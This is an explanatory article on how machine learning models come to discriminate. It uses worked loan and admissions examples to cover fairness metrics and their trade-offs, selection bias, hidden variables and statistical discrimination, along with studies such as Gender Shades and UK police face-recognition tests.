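# Selection bias, hidden variables and inherited social bias: how machine learning models come to discriminate

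## What does it mean for a machine learning model to discriminate?

Algorithmic discrimination, also called algorithmic bias, occurs when a computer system that scores, ranks or selects people treats one group worse than others without justification. Most research on it concerns machine learning, a family of methods in which a program uses records of past cases to derive a rule for making predictions. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, employers to shortlist applicants, and courts to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The builders of these systems rarely intend to disadvantage anyone. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to score job seekers on their prospects, and it systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann,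 2025) lists this case alongside others from criminal justice, health care and the policing of welfare fraud.

### How a bank trains a model

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a small loan. It begins with a table of people who borrowed in the past. This table is the training data, and four invented rows of it might look like this:

| Borrower | Monthly income | Years in current job | Missed payments last year | Repaid the loan? |
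|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,100 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | €3,400 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 3 | €1,800 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | €2,600 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Each row is one case. The three middle columns are features, the facts that the model may use to make a prediction. The last column is the label, the result that the bank wants to know in advance.

A learning algorithm then looks for a formula that turns the features into a number, called the score, that is close to the label, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. One old and simple method picks the formula with the smallest sum of squared differences between score and label across all rows. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, compare the ideal score to a lookup table that gives, for every combination of features, the share of people with that combination who repaid. With three features and a million borrowers, the bank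 could nearly build this table by counting, but with fifty features most combinations occur once or never. The algorithm therefore has to approximate, for instance by assuming that each missed payment lowers the score by a fixed amount.

To turn a score into a decision, the bank needs a cut-off, which depends on how much it loses on a default and earns on a repaid loan. If a default costs one and a half times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even on applicants with a 60% chance of repaying (0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5), so it approves those above 60% and refuses the rest. Nobody has to think about groups of people at any point in this procedure.

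### Protected attributes and the law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Characteristics like these, on which law or ethics forbids certain differences in treatment, are called protected attributes.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Examples are a loan officer who rejects women out of dislike and, in principle, a bank whose formula subtracts points based on an applicant's sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification, and its reach in US law remains contested. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) describes the first as "formal" and "intentional" and the second as "unjustified"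 and "avoidable". The European Union similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (Weerts, 2021) gives redlining as the classic indirect case. American companies denied services in postal codes they marked as too risky, which were mostly Black neighbourhoods.

Under the second doctrine, a rule that harms one group more may still be lawful if the employer or lender can point to a legitimate aim, such as business necessity. A gap between groups is therefore a reason to examine the rule, but does not by itself make it unlawful.

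### Comparing two groups

People have to measure the gap between two groups before they can argue about whether it is justified, and there is more than one way to measure it. The table uses an example with 100 applicants from each group and a model that gives only two scores, 80% and 40%, to keep the arithmetic easy. Because the counts are invented, the table can include what the refused applicants would have done, which a real bank never finds out.

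| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 80%, approved | 75 | 25 |
| of these, repay | 60 | 20 |
| Score 40%, refused | 25 | 75 |
| of these, would have repaid | 10 | 30 |
| **Selection rate** | 75% | 25% |
| **Error rate:** good borrowers refused | 10 of 70 (14%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| **Error rate:** defaulters approved | 15 of 30 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| **Calibration:** repayment at score 80% | 80% | 80% |
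| **Calibration:** repayment at score 40% | 40% | 40% |

Group B's selection rate is a third of group A's. That falls well short of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law that fairness researchers have widely borrowed. As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains, the rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The error rates look bad too. People in group B who would have repaid are about four times as likely to be refused as their counterparts in group A, while defaulters in group A get loans far more easily. Yet the scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same average result whatever their group, so the bank can truthfully reply that a score of 80% means the same thing in both groups.

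Repairing either of the first two measures can break the third, so that approved borrowers no longer repay at the same rate in both groups. Suppose the bank equalises selection by also approving 50 of group B's 75 low scorers, picked at random, and 20 of those 50 repay. Both groups now have 75 approvals, but 60 approved borrowers repay in group A and only 40 in group B. Barocas and colleagues warn about this pattern in hiring, since a company that selects carelessly from one group gives that group a poor track record, which then seems to confirm the original suspicion. The bank is also applying a different rule to people because they belong to group B, which reintroduces disparate treatment. Or suppose the bank finds another model with equal error rates, one that approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of defaulters in each group. In group A that makes 56 good loans and 6 bad ones, so 90%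 of approved borrowers repay. In group B it makes 40 good loans and 10 bad ones, so 80% repay.

The problem arises because 70% of group A would repay but only 50% of group B would. If the same score means the same chance of repayment in both groups, group B must receive lower scores on average. A single cut-off will then usually refuse a larger share of group B, including people who would have repaid. Forcing the selection or error rates to match makes the same score, or the same approval, correspond to different chances of repayment in the two groups.

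Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this conflict. A calibrated score can give the same average score to both groups' good borrowers, and the same average score to both groups' defaulters, only if the groups have the same overall repayment rate or the features allow perfect prediction. Even if calibration and the equal averages hold only approximately, one of those two situations must also approximately hold. The proof does not depend on how the score is produced, so it applies equally to human loan officers and computers. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when repayment rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: equal score distributions (which give equal selection rates at any cut-off), equal error rates and calibration.

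The best-known dispute in the field is over COMPAS, a tool that gives US courts a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both claims could be true, and because the two groups reoffended at different rates, some conflict between the two measures was unavoidable.

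Real credit scores show it as well. Barocas and colleagues used published US Federal Reserve data on the credit scores, race and later payment behaviour of 174,047 people as of 2003. People with similar scores repaid at roughly similar rates in all racial groups. But when they chose the most profitable cut-offs, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, the share of reliable borrowers who got a loan was twice as high among Asian as among Black people. Defaulting also harms the borrower, and when acceptance rates were equal across groups, the share of eventual defaulters who got a loan was more than three times as high among Black as among Asian people.

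There are decent arguments for judging fairness by either calibration or error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if scores are not calibrated by group, whoever uses them has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Error rates show who is harmed by the model's mistakes, and a good borrower in group B who is wrongly scored as risky is harmed even if the scores are right on average. Calibration alone is weak evidence that a bank's model is fair. It mostly shows that the software works, because ordinary training tends to produce calibration without anyone aiming for it, at least where the features reveal a person's group.

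The measures have further weaknesses. Error rates and calibration are both calculated against the label, so if the label records a prejudiced judgement, a model that reproduces the prejudice will score well. Barocas makes this point about what he calls tainted examples. Selection rates are also unstable in small groups. In a group of eight applicants, a single decision moves the rate by more than twelve points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara also notes that a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that selection rates match even though the model applies a different logic to members of that group.

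A longer list of tests doesn't settle whether a model discriminates, either. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on any finite list and still fail another. This is perhaps less alarming than it sounds, since any difference between the groups' data counts as a possible violation under the theorem, including differences nobody would call unfair. The result is a stronger argument against certifying a model as fair than against measuring its fairness.

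### Two meanings of "bias"

Part of the confusion in these debates arises because "bias" has two meanings. In statistics, it means systematic error, where estimates keep missing in the same direction. In ordinary speech, it means unfair treatment. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) covers both by defining bias as systematic deviation from some norm. The norm is accuracy in the first sense and how people ought to be treated in the second.

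Statistical bias and discrimination can each occur without the other. If our bank's records all come from boom years, its model may overestimate everybody's chance of repaying by the same five percentage points. This statistical bias may cost the bank a lot of money, but it need not wrong one group relative to another. For the reverse case, Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university where racism holds minority students back. Accurate records will show those students succeeding less often, and a model trained on the records will correctly predict the same for future minority students, so it has no statistical bias. If the university uses the predictions to decide admissions, it penalizes applicants for the effects of its own racism. If it uses them to decide who gets extra support, the same students may benefit. So accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is free of discrimination, and the moral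 judgment depends partly on how people use its predictions.

### Rows, columns and entries

Measuring a gap between groups does not show what caused it. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable job candidates, so he also collects more data on women, but his model does not improve. His labels are ratings by human assessors, so the additional data has the same bias.

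One way to sort the causes is by where they sit in the table of training data.

- **Selection bias** concerns which rows are there. A bank that has always lent through city branches will have hardly any farmers in its table, and its scores for farmers will be little better than guesses.
- **Hidden variables** concern which columns are missing, whether the absent fact affects the result or identifies a person's group. If the bank does not record rent payments, a tenant who has paid on time for ten years can look exactly like one who has not.
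- **Inherited social bias** concerns what the entries record. The income column may report, quite accurately, wages that employers set lower for women.

Other researchers classify bias differently. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), as summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguished preexisting bias (from social institutions and practices), technical bias (from technical constraints) and emergent bias (from the context of use). Inherited social bias is close to the preexisting kind, while missing rows and columns can have either social or technical origins. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, examined the process of data mining in light of American antidiscrimination law, so their categories follow the choices a company might have to answer for. Suresh and Guttag's scheme follows a model from data collection to use. It had six sources of harm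 in 2019, and a later version, set out in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), has seven: historical, representation, measurement, learning, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias. Historical bias corresponds roughly to inherited social bias, and representation bias to selection bias. Measurement bias includes both missing columns, where important factors are left out, and entries that are wrong in different ways for different groups.

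The threefold division is a working tool, and its parts overlap. For example, loan officers might distrust a certain group and refuse most of its applicants. Their prejudice is social bias. As a result, the data contain few repayment results for that group, which is selection bias. If the officers went by an accent that nobody recorded, the accent is a hidden variable. Weerts doubts that anyone working on a real system can normally tell for certain which of these biases have shaped it.

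The division also leaves out faults that don't come from the training data. Some come from the learning method. The relation between blood glucose and HbA1c, a standard blood marker for diabetes, differs between sexes and ethnic groups, so a single formula for everyone may fit no group well even if the data are good. Others arise after the model is finished, such as when a judge gives a high risk score more weight for a Black defendant than for a white one.

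## What happens when a group is rare or missing in the training data?

In the simplest form of selection bias, the training data contain few or no examples from some group, and a model tends to make more mistakes about that group. One reason is that training minimises the total error across all examples, so a group with nine times as many examples has nine times as much weight.

### How the larger group sets the rule

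Suppose a college admits people by a single test. Applicants from group A can manage the course if they score at least 60. Applicants from group B can manage it if they score at least 50, perhaps because they took the test in their second language and their scores understate what they know. In each group, 20% of people score between 50 and 59. The learning algorithm has to find one cut-off for everybody, using the college's records of 900 people from A and 100 from B.

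With a cut-off of 60, the model is right about everyone in A but refuses 20 people in B who would have managed. With a cut-off of 50, it is right about everyone in B but admits 180 people in A who would struggle. Training minimises the total number of errors, so the cut-off ends up at 60. The finished model is 98% accurate overall, but 100% accurate for A and only 80% for B.

An obvious remedy is to collect equal numbers from both groups. The table shows the result, assuming scores in the fifties are evenly spread.

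| Training data | Errors at cut-off 60 | Errors at cut-off 55 | Errors at cut-off 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 A, 100 B | 20 (all B) | 100 (90 A, 10 B) | 180 (all A) |
| 500 A, 500 B | 100 (all B) | 100 (50 A, 50 B) | 100 (all A) |

With 500 people from each group, every cut-off from 50 to 60 makes 100 errors. An algorithm that only minimises the number of errors could return either 55, which divides them equally between the groups, or 60, which puts them all on group B. Even a small majority breaks the tie. With 510 people from A and 490 from B, a cut-off of 60 makes 98 errors and a cut-off of 50 makes 102, so the algorithm returns 60 and all the errors again fall on group B.

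Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, point out that minimising the average error is a choice, and that an algorithm could instead minimise the error rate of whichever group fares worst. In the college example, this leads to a cut-off of 55, where 10% of each group gets a wrong decision. But with the original 900 and 100 people, the number of errors rises from 20 to 100. Kirat and colleagues also reproduce an example with artificial data, in which ordinary training gets 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right, while the alternative gets 83% and 82%. Whether the alternative is better depends on how serious the errors are and whom they hurt.

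The college could avoid this trade-off if it could use two cut-offs, 60 for A and 50 for B. It would then make no errors, but using separate cut-offs would be disparate treatment.

### Too few cases, one rule for everyone, or a misleading filter

The college would have the same difficulty with a million records, because one rule has to serve groups with different patterns. Pooling groups can even reverse a pattern. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of income and reoffending. Women on average earn less than men and reoffend less, so in pooled data a higher income may appear to go with more reoffending. Once the model takes sex into account, a higher income most likely goes with less reoffending.

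When a group has few cases in the training data, estimates about it are imprecise. Suppose a bank has lent to only 25 farmers, 20 of whom repaid. Its best estimate of farmers' repayment rate is 80%, but with the usual margin of error the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 96%. Finer patterns are even harder to detect. Farmers may miss payments in spring and catch up after the harvest, which would make a missed payment a weaker sign of default for them than for an office worker. But 25 farmers are too few to reliably distinguish this pattern from chance, so the algorithm will mostly treat a farmer's missed payment like an office worker's. This problem, unlike the college's, shrinks as the bank lends to more farmers.

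Selection can also create a relationship between two features that are unrelated in the general population. Suppose a college admits anyone who is good at maths or music, and the two talents are unrelated among its 400 applicants.

| | Good at music | Not good at music |
|---|---|---|
| **Good at maths** | 100 admitted | 100 admitted |
| **Not good at maths** | 100 admitted | 100 refused |

Half of the musicians who apply are good at maths, and so are half of the other applicants. Among the 300 students the college admits, still half of the musicians are good at maths, but all of the others are, because the college admits non-musicians only if they are good at maths. Musical talent therefore looks like a sign of weak maths in the student records. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

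A false relation of this kind can put a whole group at a disadvantage. Suppose half the applicants come from group A, whose schools offer music lessons, and half from group B, whose schools mostly do not. The groups are equally good at maths, but 80% of A and only 20% of B are good at music. A model trained on the student records to predict mathematical talent would give musicians a score of 50% and everyone else 100%. If the college used it on new applicants, the average score would be 60% for group A and 90% for group B, although the true figure is 50% in both. Another 10,000 student records would not help, because those students would all have passed through the same filter; the college would need records of the people it refused. Lenders have a similar problem, called selective labels, because they only see whether the people they approved repay.

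### How groups go missing

Researchers often use whatever data they can easily get, which statisticians call a convenience sample. Labeled Faces in the Wild, long a standard test collection for face recognition, consists of photographs of celebrities. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that 77.5% of the people in the collection are male and 83.5% are white. A high score on it is weak evidence that a system recognises Black women well.

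Scraping the web yields far more data, but some groups can still be rare or missing. Builders of large face collections usually run a program over millions of online photographs to find the ones with faces in them. MegaFace, for example, contains a million images picked from a Flickr collection this way. If the program overlooks some people's faces more often than others', it leaves out more of their photographs before anyone has looked at the collection.

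Other people are missing because they never had access to the service that produced the records. A hospital's files describe patients who could get to the hospital and, in many countries, pay for treatment. Similarly, Kirat and colleagues note that photo data sets for recognising everyday household objects over-represent rich countries, and that systems trained on them do badly in the homes of poorer families.

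Barr and colleagues describe members of protected groups who withhold information because they fear that someone will use it against them. An analyst who deletes incomplete rows can then make these groups even rarer in the data. For example, if a dataset has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 5% of A and 30% of B leave a question blank, deleting every incomplete row leaves 855 people from A and 70 from B. Group B's share falls from 10% to 7.6%.

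A group may also be present in the right numbers but poorly recorded. Buolamwini and Gebru mention that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, so photographs of darker-skinned people can lose detail before any algorithm processes them. A representative sample can also include too few members of a group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a representative sample of 2,000 people contains about 20 of its members. The bank with 25 farmers might therefore do no better with a sample that accurately reflects the country's workforce.

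### Gender Shades

The study that brought this problem to wide attention tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Buolamwini, at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru, at Microsoft Research, first examined two existing test collections. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first. Software could therefore score well on either collection while misclassifying most darker-skinned women.

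They therefore built a collection of their own, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin tones. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the upper three types as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the result. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial products, with these error rates:

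| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The first column hides most of the differences between groups. Splitting the results only by sex or only by skin type would still hide much of them, because Face++ did almost perfectly on darker men and very badly on darker women.

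To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were of consistent quality and included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's product making no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassifying 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

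The study measured the gap in errors but could not test its cause, because none of the companies disclosed their training data. It is therefore not proof that unbalanced training data cause unequal errors, though it is often cited as such. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few examples of certain facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman, which may correlate with darker skin. The Face++ result fits this explanation better than it fits a simple difficulty with dark skin.

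### Face recognition tests in 2025 and 2026

Those figures are nine years old, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. The largest tests of recognition come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which evaluates algorithms that developers submit. Its 2019 study of demographic differences used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

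NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, separates two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. It depends heavily on image quality, so poor lighting on dark skin, or a camera set at the wrong height for very tall or short people, can produce a gap between groups. A false positive is a match between two different people, and it happens even with excellent photographs. NIST names under-representation of a group in the training images as one possible cause. This is plausible, because an algorithm trained on few faces from a group may not learn the details that distinguish its members, and would then score strangers as too similar. To compare groups, NIST fixes a single threshold for each algorithm, at which about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a match, and calculates the false positive rate separately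 by sex, age group and region of birth.

In Britain, police forces search a national database of custody photographs for people who resemble a suspect. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, reports that forces ran 252,798 of these retrospective searches in 2024. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software behind that database, made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. When a volunteer's own picture was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When it was not, the software should have returned nobody, but it sometimes returned someone. How often it did so depended on how similar two faces had to be to count as a match.

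| Similarity threshold | Correct person found | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At the middle threshold, women account for almost all of the false positive rate for Black people, since the rate for Black men is 0.4%. The strictest threshold removes the false positives, but the inequality then appears in the false negatives. At that threshold, the system finds 98% of the Asian people who are in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

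A false positive puts people whose photographs are in the database at risk, because an officer may mistake one of them for the suspect. How often that happens to each group also depends on whom the police search for. At the loosest threshold, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrongly returned top candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory adjusted the searches to match police arrest numbers, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%.

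Investigators have resisted strict thresholds, which give them fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. In November 2026 a police inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken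 matches, as of March 2026.

Newer software can do much better on the same faces. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm by Idemia for its next matching service, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers. Over a wide range of thresholds, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned no false matches, so there was no gap between groups. Gaps reappeared outside that range. At a very strict setting, for instance, it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The test also used mostly good photographs of 401 people, so the perfect result may not hold for blurred frames from a shop's camera.

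Live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, are harder to judge because false alerts are rare. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), one threshold that police have used produced false alerts for only three volunteers, even with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. They were an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. Three cases are too few to show whether the false alert rate differs between groups. At a slightly lower threshold, there were more false alerts and the difference between groups was statistically significant.

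Cognitec's and Idemia's algorithms were given the same faces, so their results together count against the idea that some groups' faces are simply harder to tell apart. The results do not show that Idemia used a better mix of training images, because it may have had more images of everyone, or a better method. Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier research in which systems from Western countries and systems from Asian countries each tended to do better on their own populations. This is some indirect evidence that the mix matters, but developers in different countries differ in more than their data.

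### Experiments that change the training mix

To find out whether the mix of patients in the training data matters, researchers have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues did this in *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2020). They trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using training sets in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the patients, then tested each model on women and men separately. They repeated the experiment with two large public image collections and three types of neural network. Models did worst on whichever sex was absent from their training data. Even when the rarer sex made up a quarter of the patients, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with an even split.

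Burlina, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence Bias in Retinal Diagnostics*, tested a more selective gap in the training data. Their models used photographs of the retina to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist. The researchers kept healthy retinas from darker-skinned people in the training data but removed all the diseased ones. The resulting model correctly classified about 73.0% of images from lighter-skinned people and 60.5% of images from darker-skinned people. They then added artificial images of diseased retinas from darker-skinned people, generated by another model, and the figures became 72.0% and 71.5%.

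Their design resembles the example of the college that admits students for maths or music, because removing certain cases made a dark retina look like a sign of health. It also shows that a group can have plenty of rows in the training data and still lack the cases a model needs to learn from. The test was fairly small, with a margin of error of six or seven points on each figure, so the near-perfect equality at the end is partly luck. The original gap of 12.5 points is harder to attribute to chance.

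### When more data helps

To see when extra cases help, we can return to the college with one test, keeping the 900 people from group A and varying the number from group B. In one version, the algorithm must again find a single cut-off for both groups. In the other, it can set a separate cut-off for B, at the lowest score of anyone from B in the records who managed the course.

| People from B in the training data | Share of B wrongly refused, single cut-off | Share of B wrongly refused, separate cut-off |
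|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | about 7% |
| 100 | 20% | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 0% | about 0.1% |

With a separate cut-off, the only problem is too few cases. Of 10 people from B, about two score in the fifties, and the lower of the two scores will average about three points above the true limit of 50. Of 100 people, about 20 score in the fifties, and the lowest will be about half a point above 50. Adding 90 people to the first 10 therefore reduces wrongful refusals by about six percentage points, and adding another 900 reduces them by less than one. Estimates of averages also improve less with each added case. To halve the margin of error on the farmers' repayment rate, the bank needs four times as many farmers.

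With a single cut-off, the additional people make no difference until group B outnumbers group A. Then the cut-off jumps from 60 to 50, and the errors move from group B to group A, because the college starts admitting the 20% of group A who will struggle.

Real models have many features and usually fall between these two versions. A large neural network can often infer from the other features which pattern applies to a person, so it may learn a separate rule for a group without being designed to. More examples from the rare group can then help a lot. A simple formula with few features cannot adapt this way.

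Balancing the table without collecting new data adds no information about the smaller group, B. If the college deletes 800 of its 900 records from group A, the two groups are equal in size, but it has less information about A. If it instead copies each record from B nine times, it changes how much each group's errors count, as other forms of reweighting do.

More data also cannot correct problems in the existing data. Kirat and colleagues regard collecting more data as a reasonable answer to selection bias, but not to labels that measure the wrong thing or to records that accurately reflect an unequal society. In Suresh and Guttag's example, for instance, more data would not correct for the biased assessors.

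Recent results from industry are encouraging, though they provide little evidence about the role of data. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest software for estimating age from a face has smaller average errors and smaller gaps between groups. In the same outlet's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says that later versions of its police software greatly reduced bias. Police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current. Gaps shrink partly because an algorithm that makes almost no mistakes cannot make many more of them about one group than another. Face recognition can become that accurate because a good photograph usually contains enough information to identify the person. The data for many other predictions is less complete. However many test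 scores the college collected, it still would not know which applicants had taken the test in their second language. A single column recording that fact would improve predictions for group B more than any number of extra rows.

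## How can a fact that nobody recorded make a model unfair?

The college's missing column is a hidden variable. When a hidden variable affects the result, the learning algorithm attributes part of its effect to recorded features that are correlated with it and spreads the rest over everyone as an average. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. Barr and colleagues write that builders omit a variable either because they overlook it or because they deliberately exclude it as a possible proxy for a protected group. Often the reason is simply that nobody recorded it.

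### How the effect moves to another column

Suppose a bank predicts repayment from monthly income alone, although it also matters whether people pay their rent on time. Among people with the same rent history, each additional €1,000 of income raises the chance of repaying by 4 percentage points. Among people with the same income, always paying the rent on time raises it by 20 points. Higher earners also tend to be more punctual, so with each additional €1,000 the share of punctual payers rises by 10 percentage points. If the bank fits a straight line to income and repayment, the slope will be 4 + 20 × 0.10 = 6 points per €1,000. The general formula is:

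*estimated slope = true slope + (effect of the omitted variable × its slope on the included variable)*

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives this by comparing a "long" regression, which contains both variables, with a "short" regression, which omits one of them. The error disappears if the omitted variable has no effect or is unrelated to the included one. If higher earners were less punctual, the estimated slope would be too small, or even negative if the relation were strong enough.

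A bank that has only incomes and wants only predictions is right to use the slope of 6, because income carries some information about rent payments. But the slope doesn't correctly explain why people repay, and this puts some of them at a disadvantage. If a group earns €1,000 less than average but pays its rent as punctually as everyone else, the model subtracts 6 points from its members' scores, including 2 points for late payments they did not make.

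Models more flexible than a straight line have the same problem. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to causal estimates made with machine learning. It showed that an analyst can put an upper limit on the bias without measuring the omitted variables, by judging the most those variables could explain.

### A bank that does not know who pays the rent

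For example, a bank might have 1,000 loan applicants from two groups, all with the same income. Applicants who always paid their rent on time have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, and the others have a 70% chance, but the bank has no record of their rent payments. Group A makes up 75% of the applicants, and 40% of its members always paid on time. Group B makes up the other 25%, and 80% of its members always paid on time.

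Half of all applicants are punctual (0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80%), so the model predicts the average of 70% and 90%, which is 80%, for everyone. The true averages are 78% for group A and 86% for group B. The model's error for each group follows from a short formula, in which a positive result means that the group repays more often than the model predicts:

*a group's average error = effect of the hidden variable × (group's average of that variable − overall average)*

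For group A this gives 20 × (0.40 − 0.50) = −2 points, and for group B it gives 20 × (0.80 − 0.50) = +6 points. Group B's error is three times as large because group A has three times as many members, which puts the overall average closer to group A's. Balancing the groups would redistribute the error without removing it. With equal numbers from A and B, the model would predict 82% for everyone, and both groups would be off by 4 points in opposite directions.

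Suppose a default costs the bank about four and a half times what a repaid loan earns, so it approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above 82%. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 applicants under three models.

| Applicants | True chance of repaying | Model with income only | Model with income and group | Model with income and rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from A, punctual | 90% | 80%, refused | 78%, refused | 90%, approved |
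| 450 from A, not punctual | 70% | 80%, refused | 78%, refused | 70%, refused |
| 200 from B, punctual | 90% | 80%, refused | 86%, approved | 90%, approved |
| 50 from B, not punctual | 70% | 80%, refused | 86%, approved | 70%, refused |

The first model refuses everyone, so both groups have a selection rate of zero. The burden is still unequal, because 80% of group B but only 40% of group A would have received a loan if the bank had known about their rent.

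### Statistical discrimination

The second model uses group membership as a feature, and its predictions are correct on average for both groups. It approves everyone in B, including the 50 who do not pay their rent on time, and refuses everyone in A, including 300 people with a 90% chance of repaying. A punctual applicant from A and a punctual applicant from B have the same income and rent history, but only the one from B gets a loan.

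Economists call this statistical discrimination. A decision-maker who lacks a fact about an individual uses the average of the individual's group instead, which can happen without dislike of anybody. The second model makes the bank money and the first makes none, but recording rent would earn the bank four times as much as recording the group. Under US law, a lender that used group averages this way for race or sex would be engaging in disparate treatment, even if the averages were accurate.

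The theory goes back to two American economists, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow. Phelps argued in 1972 that when employers cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, they combine the applicant's test result with the average for the applicant's race or sex. Arrow showed in 1973 how such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect a group to be unqualified and do not reward its members for training, fewer of them will train, and the group will be less qualified as a result.

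Groups can fare differently even if their averages are the same, because the information about one group may be less reliable. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, model a mortgage lender who takes a weighted average of an applicant's credit score and the average for the applicant's group, giving the score less weight the noisier it is. Suppose two groups both repay 80% of the time, and an applicant from each has a score that corresponds to a 90% chance of repaying. If the lender gives the score a weight of 0.8 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, its estimates are 88% and 84%. With a cut-off of 85%, it approves only the first applicant. This can happen even if the lender does not know which group the applicants belong to, provided it can see that one has a much shorter credit record.

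### Errors in a group's favour

Noise can also help an applicant. If the same two applicants had scores suggesting 70%, the lender's estimates would be 72% and 76%, and with a cut-off of 75%, only the applicant with the noisier score would get the loan. In general, poor information pulls estimates towards the group's average, which harms the group's strong applicants and helps its weak ones.

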